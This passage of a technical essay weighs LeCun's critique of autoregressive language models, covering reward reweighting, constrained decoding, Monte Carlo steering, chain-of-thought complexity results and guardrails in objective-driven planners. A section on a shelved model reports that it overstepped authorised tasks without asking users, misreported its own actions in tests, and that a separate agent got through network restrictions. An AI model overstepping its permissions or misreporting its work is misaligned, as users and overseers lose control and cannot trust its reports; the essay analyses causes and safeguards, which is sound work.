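Here x is a whole answer, r(x) is its reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best result of this training is therefore the original model with its answers reweighted by reward. According to *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025), several common training methods, including PPO and DPO, are based on the same objective.

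If an acceptable answer gets a reward of 1 and a bad one gets 0, training with β at 0.2 multiplies the odds of an acceptable answer by exp(5), or about 148. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000.

| Bad answers before training | After, with β = 0.2 | After, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007% | 0.00005% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 40% | 0.4% |

The share of bad answers never reaches zero while rewards are finite, so even perfect training of this kind makes the model comply usually, not always. The last row shows that if an odd prompt makes the original model almost certain to misbehave, a penalty for drift that is harmless on ordinary prompts can leave a lot of misbehaviour in place.

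A real network may also miss this optimum, especially on prompts far from those in training. And the reward may favour the wrong thing, as when tests give no credit for "I don't know". But because the reward applies to whole answers, the probability of each token at the optimum depends on where the answer is likely to go next.

### Forbidding tokens

Constrained decoding enforces a rule with an ordinary program instead of training. Before the sampler draws each token, the program finds the tokens that could still lead to a permitted output. It masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the common case in which the rule is a formal grammar, such as the syntax of a programming language, and a parser identifies the tokens to mask.

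For example, if a form has a field for a person's age, the program can allow digits there and block letters. Even if the network gives a letter a probability of 99 per cent, the sampler will never draw it. No prompt can change this, because the mask doesn't depend on anything the network has learned. So an auto-regressive model can be guaranteed to follow rules, at least rules about format. The guarantee covers only finished outputs, because a text that reaches its length limit before the last closing bracket is invalid.

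A grammar can't guarantee that the content is right. It can keep an age between 0 and 120, but it can't ensure that the age belongs to the right person. It also can't stop a model from revealing a customer's details in a free-text field, because the same words may be harmless in one conversation and a breach of privacy in another.

Masking also changes which permitted outputs the model produces. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each either A or B, and the rule allows only AA and BB. The model starts with A 90 per cent of the time. After A, it writes another A only 1 per cent of the time, whereas after B it writes another B 90 per cent of the time. Without a mask, the two permitted outputs have these probabilities:

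P(AA) = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

P(BB) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

AA therefore accounts for 0.009/0.099, or about 9 per cent, of the total probability of the permitted outputs. But with a mask, the model produces AA 90 per cent of the time. The mask does not affect the choice of first token, because both options can lead to a permitted output. Once the model has written A, the mask forces a second A, however improbable it was.

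Something similar can happen with real text. Suppose the rule allows only "Yes" or "No", and the model would most likely have written "No one knows". After it writes "No", the mask blocks "one", so the output reads as a denial instead of a statement that the answer is unknown.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies this distortion as a general weakness of grammar-constrained decoding. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which all strings of five binary digits are equally likely, but a string that starts with 0 may continue only with 0. This leaves 17 permitted strings, so 00000 should come up one time in 17, but with a mask it comes up half the time.

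The correct probability of the next token v has a simple formula, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives from Bayes' rule:

P(v | text so far, rule) = P(v | text so far) · h(text so far + v) / h(text so far)

Here h is the chance that the model, writing freely from that point, would produce a permitted output. In the example with A and B, h is 0.01 after A, 0.9 after B and 0.099 at the start, so the correct probability of starting with A is 0.9 × 0.01/0.099, or about 9 per cent. A mask checks only whether a permitted ending exists, not how large h is.

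### Keeping several drafts

The simplest way to remove the distortion is to let the model write freely and throw away every output that breaks the rule. In the example, this takes about ten attempts per accepted output. If only one output in a million met the rule, it would take a million attempts.

Sequential Monte Carlo is a more economical method that develops several drafts together. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it for language models because they thought that prompts alone couldn't control such models reliably, even after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed a version that repeats three steps:

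1. Extend each draft by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply the draft's weight by the total probability that the network gave to the permitted tokens. If the mask blocked nearly everything the network favoured, the weight falls sharply.
3. Draw a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that heavy drafts multiply and light ones tend to disappear.

With ten drafts in the example, about nine start with A and one with B. At the second token, each draft that starts with A gets a weight of 0.01, and the one that starts with B gets 0.9. The nine A drafts have a combined weight of 0.09, so AA gets 9 per cent of the total weight, as it should. The result is only approximate, because there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten drafts start with A. With 50 drafts, that chance is about 0.5 per cent. Loula and colleagues note that the number of drafts needed for a good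 approximation can grow exponentially with the divergence between the masked distribution and the correct one.

The second step can also include checks that are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. For instance, a checker can run unfinished code on a test case and give the draft a weight of zero if the code crashes. Such checks make it possible to control some aspects of meaning as well as form.

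Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten drafts on four tasks. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the data-science programs and 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the other tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for the molecules, where it gives a standard score for how drug-like they are.

| Task | Model alone | With a grammar mask | Full method |
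|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a goal in a planning language | 6.3% | 8.6% | 41.9% |
| Writing data-science programs | 21.3% | not used | 40.7% |
| Writing database queries | 53.1% | 55.9% | 62.0% |
| Designing molecules (score from 0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

The researchers didn't use a mask for the data-science programs because the larger model already wrote grammatical Python reliably. But only about one in five of its programs did what the user had asked.

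Correcting the distortion accounts for only a small part of the gains. Reweighting the masked drafts, without the slower checks or the redrawing, raised accuracy on database queries from 55.9 to 59.7 per cent and made no significant difference to the planning goals. Loula and colleagues suggest the distortion may be milder in these tasks than in ordinary prose. The slower checks helped much more, partly because they added new information. In the planning task, for example, the program simulated a plan known to be correct and checked whether it led to the goal the model had written. Even with this check, the model got most of the goals wrong.

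The slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, on top of the work of writing ten drafts instead of one. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) reduces the work of masking by drawing a token and then checking it, rather than checking the whole vocabulary. The method needs fewer checks when the model already tends to obey the rule, so it gets faster as models improve. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards complete outputs, which teaches the model to avoid openings that the mask would later force into a bad ending.

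### Rules that are hard to look ahead to

All these methods approximate h, because computing it exactly is usually impractical. A program can make a letter begin with "Dear Ms Okafor" by putting those words first and letting the model continue, but a rule about how a text ends is much harder to enforce. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text ends in the word "love", which means adding up the probabilities of every text with that ending. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a text of ten tokens has 10⁴⁵ possible beginnings.

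No fast method is likely to compute the probability of a given output length for every auto-regressive model. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that this problem is hard, using an artificial model that writes m random binary digits and then checks whether they solve a logical puzzle. If they do, the model stops. Otherwise, it adds one more symbol before stopping. The probability of the shorter length is the number of solutions divided by 2^m, so anyone who could compute it could count the solutions to any such puzzle. Counting them is #P-hard, so a fast method would also solve many counting problems that have no known fast solution. The same difficulty arises when requiring an exact number of syllables or filling a gap in the middle of a text.

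Pachet and Roy suggest that this explains why language models so often miss a poetic metre by one syllable. It may be part of the reason, but a poet needs only one good line of twelve syllables, not the correct probability of every such line. A program can count the syllables and have the model try again if the count is wrong. Models might also miscount because their tokens don't correspond to syllables, as when DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

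*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit that does depend on writing one token at a time. It considers texts made up of a logical puzzle followed by one of its solutions. A small puzzle might have four switches and two conditions: either switch 1 is on, 2 is off, or 3 is on; and either switch 1 is on or 4 is off. One solution is 1101, which turns on every switch except the third. Checking a solution is easy even when the puzzle is very long. But an auto-regressive model has to assign a probability to the first digit of the solution before it writes the rest, and getting that probability right requires working out whether any solution starts with 1.

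From any puzzle, Lin and colleagues can construct a second one that always has a solution, but has a solution starting with 1 only if the original puzzle is solvable. A model with the correct next-token probabilities would therefore reveal whether any such original puzzle is solvable. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the model's running time or number of parameters would then have to grow faster than any fixed power of the text's length. More training data wouldn't help, and even approximating the probabilities to within a constant factor is too hard.

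An energy-based model can represent this distribution because it scores whole texts, but it gives up efficient sampling. An auto-regressive model can also avoid the theorem's limit by writing intermediate symbols before the visible text, much as a reasoning model does. With either approach, solving a hard puzzle that someone supplies could still require an impossibly long search.

The theorem therefore limits how well a model can find compliant answers, but a system can still withhold answers that don't comply. For example, if a school wants a timetable with no clashes, a program can check each timetable the model proposes, reject any with a clash, and report failure if none passes. The school will never receive a timetable with a clash, although it may not receive a timetable at all.

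Under certain assumptions, a general theorem also shows that if a behaviour still has some probability after training, some prompt can elicit it. This is a reason to enforce the most important rules outside the network whenever a program can check them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Many requirements are too vague for such a program. For example, an AI agent should stay within the task its user has authorised, but users rarely list every action they would allow. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after problems with this requirement. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user, and that in some tests it misreported what it had done.

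The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report. That report didn't name the evaluations, and the coverage gives no failure rates. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Without knowing where the bar was, people outside the company can't tell even roughly how often the model overstepped.

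Auto-regression can't by itself explain why the newer model did worse than its predecessor, since both presumably write one token at a time. So although one of the leading AI companies couldn't get its newest model to respect a basic limit, that failure isn't good evidence for LeCun's argument.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before finishing the work. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. These aims conflict whenever the obstacle is a missing permission.

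Under the reweighting formula, a change in the reward can easily reverse the behaviour of a model that still writes one token at a time. In an invented example, an agent needs a permission it doesn't have, and the original model is equally likely to carry on or to stop and ask. Finishing the task earns 1 point, asking earns 0.5, and carrying on without permission loses 0.2, so carrying on earns 0.8 in total. With β at 0.1, the ideal trained model carries on 95 per cent of the time. Training would then have controlled the model very well, but towards the wrong aim. If the penalty rises to 0.8, the ideal trained model carries on only 5 per cent of the time.

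This explanation is still a guess. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI plans to investigate the regression, and its cause may turn out to be something other than the reward. Long tasks also lead agents into situations their training didn't cover, as we would expect from LeCun's argument. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train the same network with different penalties for overstepping and test each version on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

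Developers can enforce part of the requirement outside the model. Software can block an agent from using a tool unless the user has approved it, and can keep a log to compare with the agent's own account of its work. This is constrained decoding applied to actions, and it too depends on how complete the rules are. In a separate incident that month, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped the training run.

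## Does fixed computation per token limit reasoning?

Some problems require many sequential steps, even when no step contains a mistake. Mathematical results strongly support LeCun's claim that fixed computation per token limits a model on these problems if it must answer immediately. The remedy is to let the model write out its steps, although according to the compounding-error formula, this should make its answers worse.

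### What is fixed

A transformer sends every token through the same number of layers in sequence. The arithmetic per token isn't quite fixed, because each layer also uses information from earlier tokens (a process called attention), which takes more work as the text grows. But this extra work is done in parallel, so it doesn't let the network carry out a longer series of steps. A network with 80 layers can do 80 layers' worth of steps in a row before its next token, however long the prompt is.

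Writing tokens lets a model run more layers in sequence. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. Information from the top layers can return to the bottom only through the sampled token. An 80-layer model that writes 100 tokens can therefore run about 8,000 layers in sequence.

LeCun accepts that total computation grows with the number of tokens. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he said he expected many systems to become able to plan and reason over the next few years, but with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of auto-regressive LLMs. The first reasoning models appeared later that year, and they still generated one token at a time.

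### What a transformer can do in one pass

Computer scientists often describe a computation as a circuit, in which simple gates pass signals to one another. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A deep circuit takes a long time to run no matter how many gates work in parallel.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that answers immediately can do no more than a class of shallow circuits called TC0. Each gate in these circuits checks whether at least a set number of its inputs are on. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, but the depth stays constant. These circuits can still multiply, divide, and add up long lists of whole numbers.

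The proof assumes that the network stores each number using a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Real networks use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, and round their calculations to fit. Under this more realistic assumption, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a tighter limit in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, which implies that a transformer of fixed depth can't even tell whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd number of 1s.

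Many problems, such as solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a sentence fits an arbitrary grammar, seem to need more depth than TC0 allows. This is unproven because nobody has shown that TC0 is smaller than the class of all problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that it is smaller. If they are right, no transformer that answers at once can solve these problems perfectly for inputs of every size.

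Merrill and Sabharwal's limits apply only to large enough inputs, so a transformer may handle small cases easily. Their model also excludes transformers that use their own earlier output as input, as chatbots do.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism. A transformer can process all the positions in a training text at once because it doesn't need to finish one before starting the next. They speculate that any equally parallel design would face similar limits. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) supports this idea. A single-layer recurrent network, which passes its internal state from each token to the next, learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Transformers and two other parallel designs, known as state-space models, didn't learn the task with a fixed number of layers. All these networks can write text one token at a time, so auto-regression doesn't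 explain the difference.

### A list of swaps

Combining rearrangements is easy to picture as people swapping rooms. Suppose five people start in rooms 1 to 5, and a list gives the swaps in order. A model that writes out the state after each swap would produce something like this:

| Swap | Ann | Ben | Cem | Dee | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann and Ben | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
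| Ben and Cem | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann and Dee | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben and Eve | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each new line depends only on the line above and the next swap, so the thousandth line takes no more steps than the first. A model that must give the last line without writing the earlier ones has to combine all the swaps inside its layers.

A network can merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, instead of combining them one by one. This works because two consecutive swaps amount to a single rearrangement. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds of merging, and a million take 20. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) found that language models trained on such problems consistently learn something close to this method. Some also work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, a shortcut that rules out half of the 120 possible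 arrangements.

A circuit of fixed depth can handle a list of any length when there are at most four people, but under the standard conjecture no TC0 circuit can do this for five. Even so, the number of merging rounds increases so slowly as the list gets longer that a network with dozens of layers could in principle handle very long lists.

The theorem therefore can't explain why models fail on very short sequences. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters two rearrangements of five items and asked for the result. Without visible reasoning, the model was right in 3 of 100 cases and typically answered with the latest rearrangement. When it wrote intermediate steps, it was right in 96 of 100. Two rearrangements need only one round of merging, so the model surely had enough layers. It had probably never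 learned to do this kind of merging without writing out the steps.

### What written steps add

Li, Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can overcome its limited depth by writing intermediate steps. They prove that with T steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, by writing the output of one gate at each step. To compute "B and not A", for example, it first writes the value of "not A", then reads that value and combines it with B. Each token it writes re-enters at the bottom layer, so the model can use all its layers to compute the next gate.

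How much this adds depends on the number of steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out what a transformer can do with different numbers of steps on an input of length n. The table's statements about what a transformer cannot do assume the standard conjectures.

| Written steps | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
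| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not finding out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the 120 arrangements of five people |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |

A few written steps add little because a wide, shallow circuit can check every possible chain in parallel. With only two symbols, ten steps allow 1,024 chains, and the circuit can keep the one in which every step follows from those before it. With 1,000 steps, there are about 10³⁰¹ chains, too many to check this way.

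The last row of the table covers most of what people use computers for, including sorting, finding routes and checking proofs. Merrill and Sabharwal prove this row's result by making a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and write one step for each step the machine takes. Their construction needs a slightly idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers. They note that running a large model for so many steps is probably impractical.

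*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) showed that transformers can always solve more problems if they are allowed enough extra steps. For any reasonable budget of r(n) steps, where n is the input length and r(n) is at least n, and any ε above zero, there are yes-or-no problems that a transformer can solve in a number of steps proportional to r(n)^(1+ε), but that no transformer can solve in a number proportional to r(n). For example, increasing the budget from a multiple of n to a multiple of n^1.01 makes new problems solvable. The proof builds on a classical theorem that ordinary computers can solve more problems when they have more time, so it doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

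This result makes LeCun's complaint precise. If a company limits the length of a model's reasoning, the model won't be able to solve some solvable problems, however well the company trains it. But any computer with a time limit has the same weakness. LeCun also objected that a model uses no more computation on an undecidable question, which no general procedure can settle, than on an easy one. That is a strange example, because extra time wouldn't give a person or a computer a general method for answering such questions.

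### Can training find the right parameters?

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training might not produce them. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. The transformers solved the task well when they used a chain of thought.

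A chain of thought also gives the model more to learn from, because the training data includes every intermediate result. To separate this advantage from the extra depth, the researchers trained other transformers to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. These transformers still did badly, so the improvement came from feeding the results back in, as the theory predicts.

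Learning a method that also works on longer problems is harder. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof et al., 2026) studies an idealised learner that sees every chain of thought up to some length and picks a simple transformer that fits them all. The paper proves that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, this learner is guaranteed to generalise to longer chains only for problems in TC0, which don't strictly require a chain of thought.

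This seriously qualifies the results about polynomial time. But it concerns guaranteed success at much greater lengths, and the theorem doesn't determine how much longer a problem must be before a model fails. Developers can also train on longer chains.

Kraus and colleagues identify two obstacles: copying long strings and finding the latest of many similar entries. To look up Ben's room after 500 swaps, for example, a model has to find the latest line about Ben and ignore all the earlier ones. Their solution is to give every item its own "signpost" token and to record changes instead of values. The model can then work out Ben's room by counting, without locating the latest entry. If Ben started elsewhere and has moved into room 3 twice and out of it once, he must be there now.

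They prove that, with an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine at lengths beyond its training. Real vocabularies are finite, so the guarantee stops holding beyond some length. In practice, small transformers trained from scratch did better on longer problems with signposts and recorded changes, and similar formatting in prompts helped three existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

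### Blank tokens and repeated layers

Extra tokens might help a model just by giving it more passes through its network, whatever they contain. Researchers have tested this with filler tokens such as rows of dots. In a 2023 test, replacing a commercial model's chain of thought with dots gave no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for the purpose.

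Larger models seem to have picked up the ability without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler (dots, numbers or letters) between a question and the place for its answer. On short systems of equations, such as finding 3y − 79 if x = 51 and y = 2x − 21, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent. Filler placed before the question didn't help, since the model hadn't yet processed the question.

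The gains were much smaller on other tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, filler raised its accuracy only from 21 to 24 per cent. Adding more filler eventually stopped helping, and very long runs reduced accuracy.

Blank filler tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel, but they don't add sequential steps. They are all fixed in advance, so none of them carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that blank tokens let a transformer of fixed depth solve every problem in TC0, but nothing beyond it. The extra parallel computation can still help a small network. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025), two-layer transformers learned to tell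 whether a string has an odd number of 1s when they were given blank tokens, but appeared unable to learn this without them.

Repeating some layers does add depth. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer with blank tokens can solve many problems thought to lie outside TC0. For example, it can track five people, because each repetition can carry out a round of merging. With more repetitions, it can solve all highly parallelisable problems, though probably not every problem solvable in polynomial time.

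*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter language model that can repeat a block of layers a varying number of times for each token. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose with more repetitions, while its scores on easier tests levelled off after fewer. The model still writes one token at a time, but the computation per token can vary. Fixed computation per token is therefore a feature of the usual transformer, and engineers can change it without giving up auto-regression.

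### Planning a rhyme

LeCun also writes in his slides that language models "can't plan their answer". He told Fridman that people decide what to say before they choose the words, often in a form that doesn't depend on any language, whereas a language model produces one word after another "instinctively".

Rhyming verse is a good test of planning ahead, because a poet who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word of the line may find that no suitable word fits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before writing the first word of the second line, the model already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It then wrote a line that ended in "rabbit".

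The researchers then changed this internal activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model was therefore using the planned word to choose the words before it.

Choosing a rhyme before writing the line shows that a model can look ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Training on next-token prediction can even encourage this, because the rhyme affects which words are likely earlier in the line. But choosing one word a line in advance is a modest kind of planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped graphs required a search over several steps, and models trained in the usual way learned to guess the first step instead.

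A longer plan might not fit into a single pass. If each stage depends on the one before, a network with a fixed number of layers will eventually run out of them. A reasoning model can write the plan down, compare it with alternatives and then write the answer. This plan consists of tokens, so it isn't the language-free planning that LeCun has in mind, but the model still produces it before the answer.

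### Do models spend more on harder questions?

A reasoning model controls how many tokens it generates, so its total computation can vary with the question. Lee measured this with documents that each list 100, 300 or 1,000 room swaps among five people and end with a question about where everyone is. The table gives the median number of reasoning tokens for two models that solved all five 1,000-swap documents.

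| Swaps | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,092 | 2,389 |
| 300 | 9,037 | 8,169 |
| 1,000 | 27,661 | 15,534 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 30 tokens per swap at every length, as a person with pen and paper would spend about the same time on each line. GPT-6.1 Sol used fewer tokens per swap on the longest documents and still got them all right. These results don't fit LeCun's description of systems that spend the same effort on easy and hard questions.

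But a 1,000-line list obviously needs more work than a short one, whereas a model may not be able to tell in advance how much work a short mathematical question needs. Models can misjudge this in both directions. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* found that reasoning models often reached the solution to an easy puzzle early and then went on exploring wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. The models wrote more on harder puzzles, until the puzzles neared the size at which they began to fail completely. They then wrote less, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

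That decline is evidence of underthinking, and it can't be due to a fixed amount of computation, because the models stopped before using all the computation available. A model may have learned that long attempts at such puzzles rarely succeed, or it may fail to detect that a puzzle needs more reasoning. Either way, the problem is how well the model has been trained to use its tokens.

The 2026 results also vary widely between models. On the documents with 1,000 swaps, Claude Opus 5.5 solved all five, GPT-6.2 Sol and a version of Gemini 4 solved four each, and Grok 4.7 solved one. Four other models solved none. One of these, Nemotron-3-Ultra, reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on every document without giving a final answer. The gap between five and none is unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences between models could be, since there were only five documents at each length.

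### Mathematics

In 2024, LeCun listed mathematics as a weakness of these models, but he now grants that AI can do it. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language.

Solving such problems shows that a system can carry out long chains of reasoning, but it doesn't show how much of this ability comes from a chain of thought. The leading companies don't publish the full designs of their best models, so outsiders generally don't know how many layers these models have or whether any layers repeat. A company may also run many attempts in parallel and pick one. Google DeepMind said its olympiad system explored several possible solutions at once.

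Models with published designs provide clearer evidence. DeepSeek-R1 has the same number of layers as DeepSeek-V3, so a deeper network can't explain why R1 managed so many more steps in the running-sum task.

### More tokens, more chances to slip

These results complicate LeCun's overall case. Writing more tokens gives a model the sequential computation he says it lacks, but according to the compounding-error formula, each added token is another chance to leave the set of correct answers.

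Both effects are real, and simple arithmetic shows when writing is worthwhile. Suppose a model that answers at once has a chance p of being right. If it writes N tokens first, it will be right unless it makes an error that it never repairs, and such errors occur at a rate of e per token. Writing then helps as long as

N < ln(1/p) / e

approximately. A random guess at the arrangement of five people has a chance of 1 in 120, and ln 120 is about 4.8. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, writing therefore beats guessing up to about 4,800 tokens. At 0.001 per cent, it does so up to about 480,000.

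Tracking swaps is close to a worst case for the compounding-error formula, because a single wrong swap makes the final arrangement wrong even if the model gets every later swap right. Lee's system uses a language model to read each event and an ordinary program to combine them. In one test it misread event 278 of 43,687, and the recorded state was wrong at every remaining position, whereas a model that reasons in writing can at least go back and check its work.

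Even on this task, the best models' error rates are low enough for long reasoning to work. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 made unrepaired errors at a rate of 0.1 per cent per token, its chance of solving a document with 27,661 reasoning tokens would be about one in a trillion, but it solved all five documents. Five successes out of five give 95 per cent confidence that the chance of success is above 55 per cent, and therefore that the rate of unrepaired errors is below about one in 46,000 tokens.

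The 27-billion-parameter model shows both effects. Without written steps, it failed at two events, but when it wrote about 240 tokens per event, it was right in all 200 tests with 8, 16 or 32 events. It got every intermediate state right in 23 of 25 tests with 64 events, 6 of 8 with 128, and 1 of 4 with 256. The last two samples are very small, but the decline is what one would expect from compounding errors.

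LeCun's two claims are therefore mathematically compatible, but evidence for one tends to make the other matter less in practice. If models need tens of thousands of tokens to solve hard problems, he is right that a single pass does too little computation. But if they solve those problems reliably, their uncorrected errors must be very rare. He could still argue that this way of reasoning is wasteful, and he recently came close to saying so when he described chain of thought as compensating for something missing.

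Lee's results give some idea of the waste. When the models only had to list the swaps and a program combined them, all seven models tested both ways solved all five of the longest documents. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this cut the median time from 136 seconds to 10 and the average cost from 33 cents to 15. An even simpler program, which looked for names in each line and used no language model, also solved every document.

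But somebody has to know in advance what the program should track, and the model has to read each event correctly. That was easy when every line had the form "X and Y swapped rooms". When Lee used 500 ordinary comments from software projects instead, a specially trained model identified the recorded change in 69 per cent of cases, against 61 per cent for a method that relied only on how common each value was.

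## Would a different kind of model avoid these limits?

LeCun's "major redesign" goes well beyond producing several tokens at once. In his Harvard slides, he recommended abandoning generative models, probabilistic models and most reinforcement learning, and instead building systems that plan by searching for good actions. Other researchers have proposed smaller changes, such as scoring whole texts or filling in many words in parallel. These designs remove some of the limits, but errors can still accumulate in all of them.

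### How an objective-driven system chooses an action

LeCun calls his design objective-driven AI. It chooses actions in four steps:

1. A perception module turns what the system senses into a state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation.
2. A world model predicts the states that a sequence of imagined actions would lead to, one action at a time.
3. A task objective measures how far the last predicted state is from the goal. Guardrail objectives add a cost if any predicted state on the way breaks a safety rule.
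4. A search procedure looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

If W is the world model, the search minimises

task cost(s_n) + guardrail cost(s₁) + … + guardrail cost(s_n), where s_t = W(s_{t−1}, a_t)

Suppose a kitchen robot has to bring a cup to the table. The task cost falls as the cup gets closer to the table, and the guardrail cost rises steeply if the robot's arm comes within 50 cm of a person. The search for actions that keep both costs low can run longer on a difficult problem, so it avoids the fixed computation per token that LeCun objects to in language models.

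LeCun notes that this is the same as model predictive control, a method that engineers already use. For long tasks, he adds several levels of planning. For a trip from an office at New York University to Paris, the top level plans to reach the airport and catch a plane. Reaching the airport becomes the goal for the level below, which plans how to get a taxi, and so on down to individual movements.

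His proposed world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A model that predicts the next video frame has to predict every visible detail, including ones that don't matter. A JEPA uses an encoder to turn the present and the future into lists of numbers, then predicts the second list from the first. Training needs an extra loss term to stop the encoder from giving every scene the same numbers, which would make the predictions perfect but useless.

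### What the guardrails can guarantee

The guardrails apply to predicted states, so they guarantee safe behaviour only if the perception module and the world model are accurate enough and the guardrails themselves describe the danger correctly. LeCun calls them "immutable", but a fixed rule can still be wrong. An engineer can write the 50 cm rule as a formula, but applying it still requires a trained network to locate the people. For a rule such as "don't mislead the user", engineers would probably have to train the guardrail itself on examples.

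Adding the penalties together can also make the search choose a plan that breaks a guardrail. If breaking the guardrail adds 10 points but takes 12 points off the task penalty, the plan with the lowest total breaks it. Engineers can avoid this by making the search reject every plan that breaks a guardrail, but then the robot needs a safe fallback when no plan passes.

Errors accumulate in the predictions too, because the world model's output becomes its next input. If each prediction adds an error of at most δ, and the world model multiplies existing errors by at most L, then after n steps

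error ≤ δ · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

Suppose the error is 1 cm per step. If L is 1, the robot's predicted position could be off by 20 cm after 20 steps, so the robot would have to plan to stay 70 cm away from people to be sure of staying 50 cm away. If L is 1.1, the error could grow exponentially, reaching 57 cm after 20 steps and over 11 metres after 50. If L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 cm.

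Model predictive control limits compounding error by carrying out only the first few actions of a plan, observing the result and planning again. Each observation replaces a prediction with a measurement, much as an AI agent can check its work by running a program. Replanning doesn't help if the harm happens before the next observation.

The search can also make prediction errors more dangerous. Suppose a world model wrongly predicts a safe outcome for one in 1,000 dangerous plans. A search for the quickest safe plan that considers 10,000 dangerous ones will find about ten that look safe, and it will choose one of them if they are quicker than the plans that are actually safe. A low average error rate is therefore not enough, because the search favors plans that look good, including those that look good only because of an error.

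### When does a JEPA recover the true variables?

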